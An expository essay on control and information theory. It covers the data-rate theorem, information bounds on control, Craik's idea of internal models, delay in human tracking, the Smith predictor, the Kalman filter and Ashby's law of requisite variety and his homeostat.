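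In a common summary of the theorem, each bit of information can improve on open-loop control by at most one bit. This is correct only if *M* is the right quantity. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines *M* as the maximum over all possible starting distributions, and a small example shows why this is necessary. A ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. Action A moves a ball from box 2 to box 1 and leaves a ball in any other box where it is. Action B moves a ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Without a measurement, either action leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

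If the controller also has a one-bit sensor that shows whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, it can use A in the first case and B in the second, and the ball always ends up in box 1. One bit of sensing improves the result by 1.5 bits because the controller can use each action only where it works well. The bound still holds, because A removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, so *M* is 1 and the bound is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

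*M* can also be negative. In a chaotic system, every available action may leave the state more uncertain than before, and the controller then needs information just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested this case on the logistic map, in which the next value of *x* is *rx*(1 − *x*). For many values of *r* the map is chaotic, and nearby values of *x* move apart by an average factor of *e*^λ per step, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Their simulated controller sensed only which cell of a grid *x* was in, and it held *x* near a target by making small changes to *r*.

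According to the bound, the controller cannot confine *x* to an interval narrower than *e*^λ grid cells. At one of the four targets, λ was 0.4088, so the minimum was about 1.5 cells. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the intervals were always slightly wider than the minimum. When the sensor had random Gaussian noise instead of a grid, the controller fell well short of the best possible result. The comparison is approximate because it uses a single λ for each target, although *r* keeps changing slightly.

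### The data-rate theorem

An unstable linear system shows the same race between spreading and sensing in a form that is easy to calculate. Take

*x*(*t*+1) = 2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*),

where *x* is the deviation from the wanted value and *u* is the controller's correction. Without a correction, the deviation doubles at every step. Suppose the controller starts out knowing only that *x* is between −1 and 1, and receives 1 bit per step, which gives the sign of *x*. If the sign is positive, *x* is between 0 and 1, so 2*x* is between 0 and 2, and a correction of −1 brings the range back to −1 to 1. The measurement halves the range and the system doubles it again. The deviation never escapes, but the controller cannot bring it to zero either.

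With three possible messages per step, or 1.58 bits, the controller can divide the range into thirds. The system then doubles the remaining third, so the range shrinks to two-thirds of its size at every step. After ten steps, its width has fallen from 2 to about 0.035. In general, *b* bits per step multiply its width by 2/2^*b*, so the range shrinks only if *b* is more than 1. The correction *u* moves the range without changing its width, so a more powerful actuator cannot make up for too few bits.

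A system with several variables has several *modes*, which are patterns of deviation that grow or shrink by their own factor λ at each step. According to the *data-rate theorem*, a controller can stabilise the system only if it receives more than

Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum includes only the unstable modes, those with |λ| greater than 1. If the factors are 4, 2 and 0.5, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The third mode dies away by itself and costs nothing. In continuous time, as *Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) explains, the minimum is the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes. A deviation that grows as *e*^*t*, with *t* in seconds, thus requires 1.44 bits a second.

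This is much the same count as for the heater and its weather patterns. When deviations double at every step, the number of control sequences the controller can choose among must double too.

The basic theorem assumes a linear system that the designer knows exactly, no disturbances after the start, and an error-free digital channel. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews several proofs for that case. Few real controllers work under these conditions, and much of the later research is about what happens when one of the assumptions fails.

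### Continuing disturbances

If a new disturbance of up to 1 unit in either direction arrives at every step, 1 bit is no longer enough even to keep the deviation within limits. The measurement and the doubling still cancel, but the range grows by the size of the disturbance each time. More messages bring it under control:

| Messages per step | Bits per step | The deviation stays within |
|---|---|---|
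| 2 | 1 | no fixed limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | ±3 |
| 4 | 2 | ±2 |
| 8 | 3 | ±1.33 |
| unlimited | unlimited | ±1 |

The last row is another form of Conant and Ashby's point about error control. Even with unlimited sensing, the newest disturbance arrives after the controller has acted. The returns from extra messages also diminish quickly. Going from three messages to four reduces the limit by a third, but going from eight to any larger number reduces it by at most a quarter.

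Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the minimum number of messages is the gain rounded down, plus one. The *gain* is the factor by which the deviation grows. A gain of 2 requires three messages, while a gain of at least 1 but less than 2 requires two. The result also covers disturbances of unlimited size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. No controller can then guarantee a fixed limit on the deviation, so "stable" means that the average size of the deviation, or of some power of it, stays bounded.

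If a one-bit sensor sends only the sign of the deviation, the controller cannot detect that a large disturbance has made the deviation a hundred times larger than expected. Kostina and colleagues solve this by using the bit for two purposes. At most steps the sensor sends the sign, and the controller narrows its range as before. At fixed intervals the bit shows whether the deviation is still inside the range. If it is not, the controller stops making corrections and multiplies the range by a large factor at each step until the deviation is inside it again, then resumes narrowing.

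The minimum is a whole number of messages because the channel carries one message from a fixed list at each step. Kostina and colleagues report that earlier work had shown that, if the length of the message can vary, an average rate of about log₂ of the gain is enough. For a gain of 2, any average rate above 1 bit is enough.

### Noisy channels, uncertain systems and nonlinear systems

Shannon's capacity does not fully determine whether a controller can stabilize an unstable system over a noisy channel. A sender can approach this capacity by coding long blocks of data, but the receiver may have to wait for the end of a block before decoding it. During that wait, the unstable system keeps multiplying the effect of any mistake. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure. *Anytime capacity* is the highest rate at which the receiver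 can keep improving its estimates of old bits so that the chance of an error in any bit falls fast enough as the delay grows. Stabilizing a system with one variable and gain λ requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂ λ.

Even a channel that passes this test may allow occasional extreme deviations. On a typical noisy channel, where no code can rule out all errors, the probability of a large deviation falls at best as a power of its size. This is much slower than the fall under a bell curve, so a designer who looks only at the average error could badly underestimate the risk of a very large one. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the analysis to several variables and shows that every unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages. A single total for the whole channel may not show that one fast-growing mode needs greater reliability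 than the others.

Uncertainty about the system also raises the required data rate. Suppose the deviation is exactly 10 but the gain could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1. Before any correction, the next deviation is then between 19 and 21, an uncertainty of 2 units despite a perfect measurement. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits that depend on the size of the uncertainty about the system as well as on the system's instability. A controller with a more accurate model of the system can therefore manage with less sensing.

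Nonlinear systems have no single equivalent of the data-rate formula. For a linear system, much the same calculation applies whether the aim is to settle at a point, stay inside a region or recover from any starting state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* points out that these aims are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems.

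Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, approach the matter from the side of performance. They set a limit on the average cost, which may include both the size of the deviations and the effort of correcting them, and ask how many bits per step a controller needs to stay within it. Their answer uses *directed information*, which adds up what each new action reveals about the system's history beyond what earlier actions had revealed. If *F* is the smallest directed information per step that meets the cost limit, then the required rate is at least *F* and, over a long run, at most about

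*F* + log₂(*F* + 3.4) + 2.

The required rate is between 100 and about 109 when *F* is 100 bits, which is a useful estimate, but it could be anywhere from 1 to about 5 when *F* is 1 bit. For linear systems, Atay and colleagues recover the sum of log₂|λ| as the minimum, though specialised results for these systems are tighter. They prove the upper limit by showing that a suitable scheme exists, but leave open how to build one.

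None of these lower bounds depends on how the controller works inside. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) states this explicitly for related limits, which apply to any controller that uses only present and past information, including one trained by reinforcement learning or deep learning. Training cannot get more than 2 bits through a 2-bit channel, but it can reduce the number of bits the task requires if the disturbance has a pattern to learn. For the target that moves one place at a time round the ring, a sensor and controller that have both learned the pattern need 1 bit per step, while a pair that treats every position as equally likely needs 3 bits.

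## Craik's small-scale model and the problem of delay

A controller that can predict what will happen next needs less information from its sensors. Craik's small-scale model might also make up for information that arrives late. Every sensor, nerve and motor adds a delay, so a moving target has changed position by the time a response takes effect.

### Bridges, tides and nerves

Craik begins chapter 5 of *The Nature of Explanation* with the power of thought to predict events. For example, an engineer can design a bridge with a sufficient margin of safety instead of building one haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. Craik divides this reasoning into three steps. The engineer translates the steel, the river and the train into numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and then translates the result back into the world, either by building the bridge or by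 recognising that a prediction has come true. Reasoning with symbols gives much the same answer as testing a real bridge with a real train.

Some machines go through the same steps. Craik's main example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add oscillations of different frequencies. Suppose a simple version has two wheels that move a cord up and down. One turns once for every 12.42 hours of tide, the period of the moon's pull, and moves the cord 2 metres each way from the average level. The other turns once for every 12 hours, the period of the sun's pull, and adds 0.7 metres each way. When both wheels are at the top, the cord shows a high tide 2.7 metres above average. About a week of tides later, one wheel is at the top when the other is at the bottom, and high tide reaches only 1.3 metres. An operator turning a crank can run through that week in moments. The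 anti-aircraft predictor similarly predicted the path of an aircraft.

Craik defined a model as "any physical or chemical system which has a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. By relation-structure he meant only that the model works in the same way as the process in the aspects being considered. It need not look like the process, just as the tide predictor looks nothing like the sea. A model can also come before or after the thing it imitates. Designers used a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because it was cheaper and more convenient than a liner, and for the same reason nobody tests plans for toy boats on Atlantic liners.

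Craik suggested that the sense organs translate outside events into patterns of nervous activity, these patterns interact in the brain, and the result excites the muscles. He thought that nerves had an advantage over most models because they only have to produce combinations of active elements. A calculating machine with enough dials can keep representing larger numbers, for example, while someone who represents them by piling up bricks will run out of bricks or the pile will fall over.

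An animal that carried a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best one, and react to situations before they arose. It could avoid a danger without "repeated bitter experience" of it. The model has to include the animal's own actions, just as the engineer's has to include the bridge as well as the river and the train.

Craik offered all this as a hypothesis. His argument was that modelling is the only method of prediction familiar from the physical sciences and that the nervous system seems mechanically capable of it, so the brain may well use it. He allowed that a mind might work in other ways too, described the physiological evidence as scanty, and did not expect his proposed experiments to be decisive. Nothing in the argument rules out a brain, or any other controller, that does without a model. (Conant and Ashby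 made the stronger claim, that a good regulator must be a model, 27 years later.)

Craik also expected every model to fail somewhere. Because a model differs from the process it imitates, it must have extra properties or be missing some. The two-wheeled tide predictor has nothing to represent the wind, so a storm can raise the sea by a metre while the cord shows an ordinary tide.

### What makes something a model

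Ashby had complained to Craik that "model" was imprecise, and the definition is too broad. Craik remarks that nature is full of processes that parallel each other, such as the emptying of a pool and the discharge of an electrified cat's fur. The pool has a relation-structure similar to the fur's, but it would be odd to call it a model of the fur. Craik says that inorganic nature has these parallel processes but lacks the receptors and nervous system to use them.

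Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, develops this into an answer to an objection by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman argued that everything resembles everything else in some respect, and that resemblance runs in both directions, whereas a portrait represents its sitter but not the reverse. Williams agrees that resemblance alone cannot make one thing represent another. A representation also needs a target and a user, whose success the resemblance helps to explain. The user's task determines which resemblance is relevant. A street map has to get the layout of the streets roughly right, while a map of the London Underground needs only the right connections between stations.

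This reading leads to a test, which Williams takes from the philosophers Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. The test is to change how well the supposed model matches its target and see whether the user's success changes. Suppose a target moves clockwise around a ring of eight positions, one place every second, and an eight-mark dial advancing at the same rate aims a gun at it. Nearby traffic lights also happen to run through eight one-second phases. The dial and the lights both have the same relation-structure as the target. Turning the dial back one place makes every shot miss, but resetting the lights does not affect the shooting, so only the dial is a model for the gun.

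If two identical targets circled at the same speed, the dial would match both, so the match doesn't determine which one the dial models. Some philosophers would decide by which target the gun is aimed at. Williams objects that a brain can run a model without acting on anything, as when it imagines something, and prefers to decide by which part of the world gave the model its structure.

Some very simple devices still pass the test. Williams mentions the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends further as the air gets warmer, so the pattern of its curvatures mirrors the pattern of air temperatures. If someone bends the strip by hand, the room will end up at the wrong temperature. But the strip can only follow the air temperature, not predict it, so it provides none of the benefits on Craik's list. A small-scale model must be able to run without its target driving it, as the tide predictor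 does.

Successful prediction does not prove that such a model exists either, as Williams concedes. A dog that has often heard a bell before meals will salivate when it hears one. The behaviourist psychologists of Craik's day, who tried to explain behaviour without inner representations, could explain this by a learned association between the two events, and calling the association a model adds nothing. According to Williams, Craik meant a more flexible ability, which includes predicting the results of actions that the animal has never tried. But Craik also counted the anti-aircraft predictor as a case of prediction by model, though it compares no alternative actions. Overcoming a delay, as the predictor does, requires a less capable model than planning a bridge.

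Pesonen disagrees more sharply in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, denying that structural similarity makes something a representation. On this view, anything can represent anything else, as long as it is adequate for its user's purpose. Scientists make good use of models that are literally false, and too much accuracy can make a model worse for explaining or understanding its target. Williams accepts part of this, since a traveller may do better with a rough sketch than with a detailed map.

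A harbour master can read the time of high water from a printed tide table as reliably as from Kelvin's machine, though the table has no moving parts. Pesonen would say that both represent the tide because both are adequate for the job, and Williams could reply that the table's sequence of figures mirrors the sequence of tides. For this purpose it hardly matters who is right, but it matters more when the harbour master needs predictions for another port. An operator can make the machine predict the tide there by changing the size and starting points of its oscillations, whereas the table covers only the port and dates it was printed for. Pesonen's criterion seems the better one for deciding what counts as a representation. But a similar relation-structure explains why some representations keep working in new conditions, and a controller in a changing environment needs representations that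 do.

### The cost of a delay

People respond to a visible error after 100 to 400 milliseconds, according to figures cited by Wolpert, Miall and colleagues (1992), in *Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking*. Suppose a controller with a delay of τ seconds copies a target perfectly, but late. If the target's position at time *t* is sin(2π*ft*), where *f* is the number of cycles per second, the controller's position is sin(2π*f*(*t* − τ)). The difference between the two is

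2 sin(π*f*τ) cos(2π*f*(*t* − τ/2)).

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, so the largest error is 2 sin(π*f*τ) times the amplitude of the target's movement. If the controller never moved, its largest error would equal that amplitude.

Copying is the simplest strategy. A slightly better one is to assume that the target will keep its present velocity during the delay, and aim for where it would then be. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the largest errors are as follows.

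| Target's frequency | Late copy | Constant-velocity prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 Hz | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 1 Hz | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 2 Hz | 1.90 | 2.64 |

A controller can follow a slow target quite well without any prediction. But with a delay of 0.2 seconds, copying a 1 Hz target perfectly but late produces more error than not moving at all. The two errors are equal when the delay is one-sixth of a cycle, which for this delay means a frequency of 0.83 Hz. Making smaller movements helps only a little. At 1 Hz, the best scaled-down copy moves 31% as far as the target, and its error is 95% of the error from not moving.

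The constant-velocity rule is a very crude small-scale model. It works while the target's path is nearly straight over the delay. At 2 Hz the target reverses direction within the delay, and the table shows that prediction is then worse than copying the target's movement late and far worse than standing still.

A model that fits the target's movement can remove the error completely. For a sine wave of known frequency, the position τ seconds ahead is

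(position) × cos(2π*f*τ) + (velocity) × sin(2π*f*τ)/(2π*f*).

This needs only the target's frequency and its position and velocity from 0.2 seconds ago. The frequency does not have to be exact. If the controller uses 1 Hz and the target oscillates at 1.1 Hz, the largest error is 0.14, compared with 1.27 for a late copy.

A model helps a late controller only if the target moves with some regularity. If the target jumps at random among eight positions on a ring, a controller that is one step late will be right one time in eight, whatever model it has. If the target moves one place in either direction at each step, the controller can be right half the time. It can be right every time only if the direction is also predictable.

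Delay is more dangerous when errors grow by themselves. Morasso, Nomura and colleagues (2019) report in *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* that someone balancing a stick on a fingertip receives sensory feedback about 230 milliseconds late, and that even a well-trained person cannot balance a stick shorter than 32 cm. For a uniform stick of length *L*, a small lean grows by a factor of *e* every √(2*L*/3*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. During the delay, the lean of a one-metre stick grows 2.4 times, and that of a 32 cm stick 4.8 times. The balancer therefore has to correct a much larger lean than the one they sense.

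Williams quotes a manuscript, unfinished when Craik died, in which Craik wrote that the brain can "outrun the physical processes which are too rapid for it" by modelling events.

### The human operator

The *British Journal of Psychology* published Craik's two-part paper on the human operator in control systems in 1947 and 1948, after his death. In it, he compared a person following a target to a sampled servo. A servo uses an error signal to move something, such as a gun turret, towards a wanted position. A sampled servo measures the error only at intervals and makes a separate correction each time.

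The evidence came from experiments by Craik and his colleague Vince, described in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013). A person followed a target that jumped unexpectedly twice. If the second jump came soon after the first, the person responded to it late, by 200 to 500 milliseconds in Vince's measurements. Psychologists call this interval of unresponsiveness the *psychological refractory period*. Craik and Vince concluded that people make two or three separate actions a second. A person plans each action from current information and then completes it without feedback, as with a throw. Craik thought that even smooth movements are made this way, and that practised people hide the joins between actions by predicting what the target will do.

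If he was right, sampling makes prediction more necessary. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and one correction every 0.4 seconds, the information guiding the hand is 0.2 seconds old at the start of each action and 0.6 seconds old at the end, or 0.4 seconds on average. If the target oscillated at 0.5 Hz, a person who moved to each sampled position without predicting would have a larger error than one who kept still.

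Another explanation for the jerky movements is an *error deadzone*, a range of small errors that a person does not bother to correct. Craik thought this unlikely because people can see errors much smaller than the ones they allow to build up before moving. Wolpert and colleagues found a way to test for a deadzone whether or not there is also a refractory period.

Two experienced male volunteers sat 50 cm from a screen that showed a spot and a stationary target. A combination of four sine waves, too irregular to predict easily, kept pushing the spot sideways, and the volunteer used a wrist-operated joystick to bring it back. Whenever the spot came within a certain distance of the target, the computer displayed it exactly on the target, creating an artificial deadzone in which the volunteer could not see any error. If people already ignore errors of up to six pixels, hiding those errors should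 not affect their tracking, but hiding larger ones should make it worse.

As the artificial deadzone grew, the average tracking error stayed level at first and then started to rise. Wolpert and colleagues took the artificial deadzone's size at that point as the size of the person's own deadzone.

| Pattern repeats every | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (slow) | 4 pixels (0.15°) | 5 pixels (0.19°) |
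| 15 seconds | 6 pixels (0.23°) | 6 pixels (0.23°) |
| 10 seconds (fast) | 7 pixels (0.26°) | 10 pixels (0.38°) |

A refractory period alone would not produce the level part of the curve. People begin corrections from a wide range of errors, so even a very small artificial deadzone would hide some errors that they would otherwise correct at the first opportunity, and their tracking would get worse.

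Craik was right that eyesight is not the limit, since even the smallest deadzone was larger than the detail the volunteer could see. The target was only about four pixels wide, so the volunteers tolerated errors that put the spot visibly off it. Wolpert and colleagues suspect that the deadzone arises between seeing the error and moving the hand. The deadzone does not seem to do much harm. The second volunteer had the larger deadzone but tracked more accurately, and Craik had argued that sampling has advantages when a task is uncertain.

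Two volunteers is a small sample. Wolpert and colleagues also tested a monkey and found deadzones of 8 to 11 pixels, but this is weaker evidence. The monkey received food for being on target, and the target's edge was 10 pixels from its centre, so the monkey may have had no reason to correct smaller errors. Wolpert and colleagues do not say that the deadzone is the only cause of jerky tracking. Gaines, in *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies*, had already argued for at least two causes, one of which depends on how much feedback the person gets.

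Van de Kamp and colleagues later returned to the refractory period in a study of 13 people, using a target that jumped twice at varying intervals. The refractory period lasted about 250 milliseconds when the joystick controlled a dot's position, 350 when it controlled the dot's velocity and 550 when it controlled its acceleration. With velocity or acceleration control, it appeared only when the target reversed direction. Craik's two or three actions a second are therefore not a fixed rhythm of the nervous system. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that people take longer to plan when the system they control is more complicated.

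They also report earlier work in which people controlled an unstable system, like a balanced stick, by tapping a joystick gently instead of holding it. People preferred about two taps a second, and coped better with unexpected changes when tapping the joystick than when holding it. So intermittent control can be reasonable, at least when each action takes time to plan.

Prediction may also determine when people act. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* describes a simulated person who follows a target with a mouse. Each correction comes with a prediction of how the error will shrink, and only the difference between the actual and predicted error counts towards another correction. In the simplest example, the simulation multiplies this difference by 20 and adds it up over time, and a correction starts when the total reaches 1. A constant difference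 of 0.5 units triggers a correction after 0.1 seconds, and a difference of 0.1 units takes 0.5 seconds. Small errors would then seem to fall in a deadzone, and an error already being corrected would prompt no new action for a while. This could account for much of the evidence on both sides, although a simulation that reproduces the behaviour does not show that people work this way.

### The Smith predictor

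Engineers have built small-scale models into controllers to deal with delay. Suppose a water bath loses no heat, and a device can warm or cool it by any amount within a minute. The thermometer is at the end of a long pipe, so it shows the temperature of three minutes ago. The bath has been 6°C too cold for some time. One controller corrects every minute for the deviation the thermometer currently shows. The other uses a *Smith predictor*, which the American engineer Otto Smith published in 1957. The table gives the bath's actual deviation from the target temperature, in °C.

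| Minute | Controller that uses the reading | Controller with a Smith predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | 0 |
| 3 | +12 | 0 |
| 4 | +18 | 0 |
| 5 | +18 | 0 |
| 6 | +12 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −18 | 0 |

The heat added in the first minute was exactly right. But the thermometer keeps reading 6°C too cold for another three minutes, so the simple controller adds the same heat three more times. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings get larger.

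The Smith predictor runs two versions of a model of the bath, and both receive the same commands as the real heater. One version has no delay and gives the temperature change that the commands should have produced by now. The other includes the three-minute delay and gives the change that the thermometer should have registered by now. The controller takes the undelayed figure, adds the real reading and subtracts the delayed figure. After one minute, the undelayed model shows a rise of 6°C, the delayed model shows no rise, and the thermometer still reads −6°C. The result is zero, so the controller stops heating.

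This model covers the effects of the controller's own actions, which are one part of Craik's small-scale model, but not disturbances from outside. If a cold flask cools the bath by 2°C, the reading does not change for three minutes, so the controller does nothing during that time. To act sooner, it would need to detect flasks with a sensor or predict their arrival from a pattern.

The model's delay must also be right. If the real delay is four minutes and the model's is three, this controller keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and by minute 14 the bath is 12°C too cold. A controller that removes only half of the estimated error each minute brings the bath to the right temperature despite the same mistake. A designer who is unsure of the model therefore has to accept a slower controller.

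The brain may contain something similar. In *Is the cerebellum a Smith predictor?*, Miall, Weir and colleagues propose that the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds one model of the limb and its muscles and another of the delays in the loop. The brain would compare the delayed prediction with the real feedback and use the difference to correct the movement and train the model of the limb. They suggest that there may be at least two such predictors, one predicting the outcome of a movement in visual terms and the other in motor terms.

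A model that predicts the result of a command is called a *forward model*. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, distinguish it from an *inverse model*, which computes the command needed to produce a desired movement. They review evidence for both kinds in the cerebellum. Behaviour that compensates for a delay does not prove that a brain uses a forward model, because the brain could also learn to issue early commands in response to familiar warning signs, without predicting any feedback, as the dog learns to respond to the bell.

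### The Kalman filter

Sensor readings are often inaccurate as well as late. The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines readings with a model's predictions and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. It repeats two operations. It uses the model to predict the next state of the system, and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

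new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction).

The *gain*, *K*, depends on two variances, which measure the typical size of an error by the average of its square. If *P* is the variance of the prediction's error and *S* that of the sensor's, then

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *S*).

Suppose a target moves at each step by a random amount with a variance of 1, and the sensor's errors have a variance of 2. The prediction's error variance eventually settles at 2, so *K* is 0.5 and the filter moves the prediction halfway towards each reading. The new estimate has an error variance of 1, half that of the sensor. The target's movement during the next step adds 1, which brings the prediction's error variance back to 2. If the target never moved, *K* would shrink towards zero and the filter would in effect average all its readings. If the target moved erratically and the sensor was very accurate,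 *K* would be close to 1 and the model would contribute almost nothing.

For a linear system with bell-curve errors of known variance, no other method gives a smaller average squared error, but this guarantee depends on the model. If the target in this example also drifts steadily right by 1 unit per step, and the model has no drift, the estimate will on average be 1 unit behind for as long as the drift lasts. Adding velocity to the quantities the filter estimates removes the lag.

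A filter can estimate several state variables at once. In a robot arm, the command specifies the turning forces at the joints, but the effect of those forces also depends on state variables such as the joint angles (Wolpert, 1997). Miall and King (2008), in *State estimation in the cerebellum*, apply the idea to the brain. On their account, the brain estimates the body's state by combining a copy of the motor command with signals from the senses. This has the same general form as a Kalman filter, with the prediction based on the copied command and the readings coming from the senses.

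To make up for a delay, the filter can run its model forward from the last reading. In the example without drift, suppose the readings arrive three steps late. The filter can estimate where the target was three steps ago with an error variance of 1, but the target has since made three random movements, each of which adds another 1, so the total variance is 4. A controller that used the late reading alone would have a variance of 5. The filter therefore reduces the variance by only a fifth, compared with a half when there is no delay. A better filter could not remove most of the remaining error, because it comes from movements that have not yet affected any reading.

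## Designing a controller that has too little variety

In an invented example, a reservoir has twenty outlets, which other people open and shut. The first passes 1 litre a minute, the second 2, the third 4, and so on, doubling each time up to 524,288. A pump with only 1,000 settings has to replace the water exactly as fast as it flows out. The outlets have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, each with a different total outflow, so by Ashby's law the pump needs that many settings.

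Ashby thought that economists, ecologists and psychotherapists often face the same shortage of variety, because they deal with systems much larger than themselves. A regulator of fixed capacity cannot exceed the law's limit by rearranging its parts. It may have to leave some things uncontrolled, as when a psychotherapist decides which symptoms to neglect. But a designer can sometimes change the problem or the regulator.

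### Wider goals and constraints

The pump can meet the goal if the goal allows an error of up to 524 litres a minute in either direction. Each setting then covers 1,049 neighbouring outflows, so 1,000 settings cover the whole range. Ashby called this lowering of standards a "somewhat trivial solution". If the error is always in the same direction, 524 litres a minute adds up to 31,440 litres in an hour, so a goal that is harmless for one minute may be too loose for a day.

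The designer may also find that the first count of disturbances was too high. Ashby called any regularity that leaves fewer possibilities than there could be a *constraint*. British traffic lights, for example, have three lamps, which could show eight combinations, but they use only four. If the people at the reservoir never open more than two outlets at once, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 combinations, and 211 settings are enough, provided they are the right ones. If someone later opens a third outlet, the constraint no longer holds and the pump may have no suitable setting.

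Some constraints make disturbances predictable without ruling any out. If the outlets went through all 1,048,576 combinations in a fixed order, the controller would need hardly any sensing, as with the target that always moves one place clockwise, but the pump would still need every setting.

Ashby used the anti-aircraft predictor, which was also one of Craik's examples, to show how a machine can depend on constraint. The predictor is useful only because an aircraft cannot change its position, speed or direction instantly, and because the aircraft's design and the pilot's habits restrict its movement further. Learning also depends on constraint, since a rat can learn a maze only if the maze keeps the same pattern from day to day.

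### Rules instead of tables

Now suppose the pump has all 1,048,576 settings, and the difficulty is choosing among them. A table that lists the right setting for every combination of open outlets has 1,048,576 entries. A much smaller mechanism could store twenty numbers, one for the flow of each outlet, and add up the flows of the open outlets.

The adding mechanism connects Ashby's theory to Craik's. It is a small-scale model of the reservoir, because its numbers combine in the same way as the flows, and it computes each response when the controller needs it. Ashby described the same saving in his own terms. Someone with a long record of a machine's behaviour can replace the record with the rule the machine follows and a list of the inputs it received.

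Ashby's example is a water bath exposed to draughts, sunshine and cold objects. If 400 of these disturbances occur in a year, in any order, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰. A successful regulator must be able to produce a different sequence of responses for each, but it needs only three reusable instructions, one for each kind of disturbance.

The rule makes the mechanism smaller but doesn't reduce the variety the law requires. In the reservoir, every combination of open outlets still needs its own pump setting, and the controller still has to find out which outlets are open. If every outlet passed 10 litres a minute, only the number of open outlets would matter, and 21 settings would be enough. A controller that used a table would also need only 21 settings, because the reduction would come from the reservoir's identical outlets.

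A rule is also easier to change. If someone widens one outlet, the adding mechanism needs one new number, while the table needs 524,288 new entries, one for every combination in which that outlet is open. If a controller's environment keeps changing, this may matter more than the space the rule saves.

A short rule is possible only if the environment has the right kind of regularity. If the correct setting for each combination were random, almost no mechanism could be much shorter than the table. A rule can also be too simple. For example, if opening one outlet lowered the pressure at the others, adding their separate flows would give the wrong total.

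### Regulation in stages

A person who corrects the temperature of a water bath by hand 100 times a day makes 36,500 corrections a year. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, which is one bit of selection. Ashby supposed that the same person could build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices about its parts and how to connect them. The thermostat would then make a year's 36,500 corrections, about 36 times as much selection as the builder made. Ashby called this *amplifying regulation*.

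Ashby compared building a thermostat to operating a crane. Coal or some other fuel powers the lift, and the driver only controls the flow of energy. Similarly, the thermostat gets the information for each correction from the bath, and none of it has to pass through the builder. The law of requisite variety therefore no longer limits the builder in the same way, though it still applies to the thermostat.

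The gain depends on repetition, since a thermostat that took 1,000 bits to build would be a waste if the bath needed correcting only ten times. It also depends on how much work the second regulator does without help. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may be able to do it as mechanics who look after air-conditioners. If the machines broke down often enough, the mechanics would be as overworked as before.

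Ashby thought that mammals use this method. Genes can specify only a limited amount of behaviour, but they can build a brain that learns, and the environment then supplies much of the information that shapes the adult. He speculated that people could amplify intelligence in a similar way, because solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from the possible ones.

### The homeostat

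Building in stages still requires a builder who can recognise a good regulator. Ashby's homeostat showed that a mechanism could find suitable settings for itself. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes two levels of feedback in the machine, which has four units, each with a pivoted magnet. The first level consists of the currents between the units. Depending on the settings, these currents either return the magnets to the centre after a push or drive them further away.

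The second level changes the settings. Each unit has a switch with 25 positions, so the four units have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, its switch moves to the next position, then moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within bounds. Only settings that work therefore remain. Ashby called a system that does this *ultrastable*.

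In one test Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he took the fibre away.

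Ashby compared an ordinary aeroplane autopilot with an ultrastable one. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it responds to a small roll by making it larger, and never stops doing so. An ultrastable autopilot would make the same mistake only until the roll became large enough to change its settings.

The homeostat has no model of its environment. It receives a signal that its present setting has failed, but no information about which setting would be better. The method therefore works only if suitable settings are fairly common and failed trials do little harm. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they passed a certain point. The homeostat receives no signal before the magnets reach that point, so it would do nothing to avoid it. A controller with a good model of the spring could try the movement in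 the model first. Craik saw this as an advantage because the controller would not have to learn every danger from experience.

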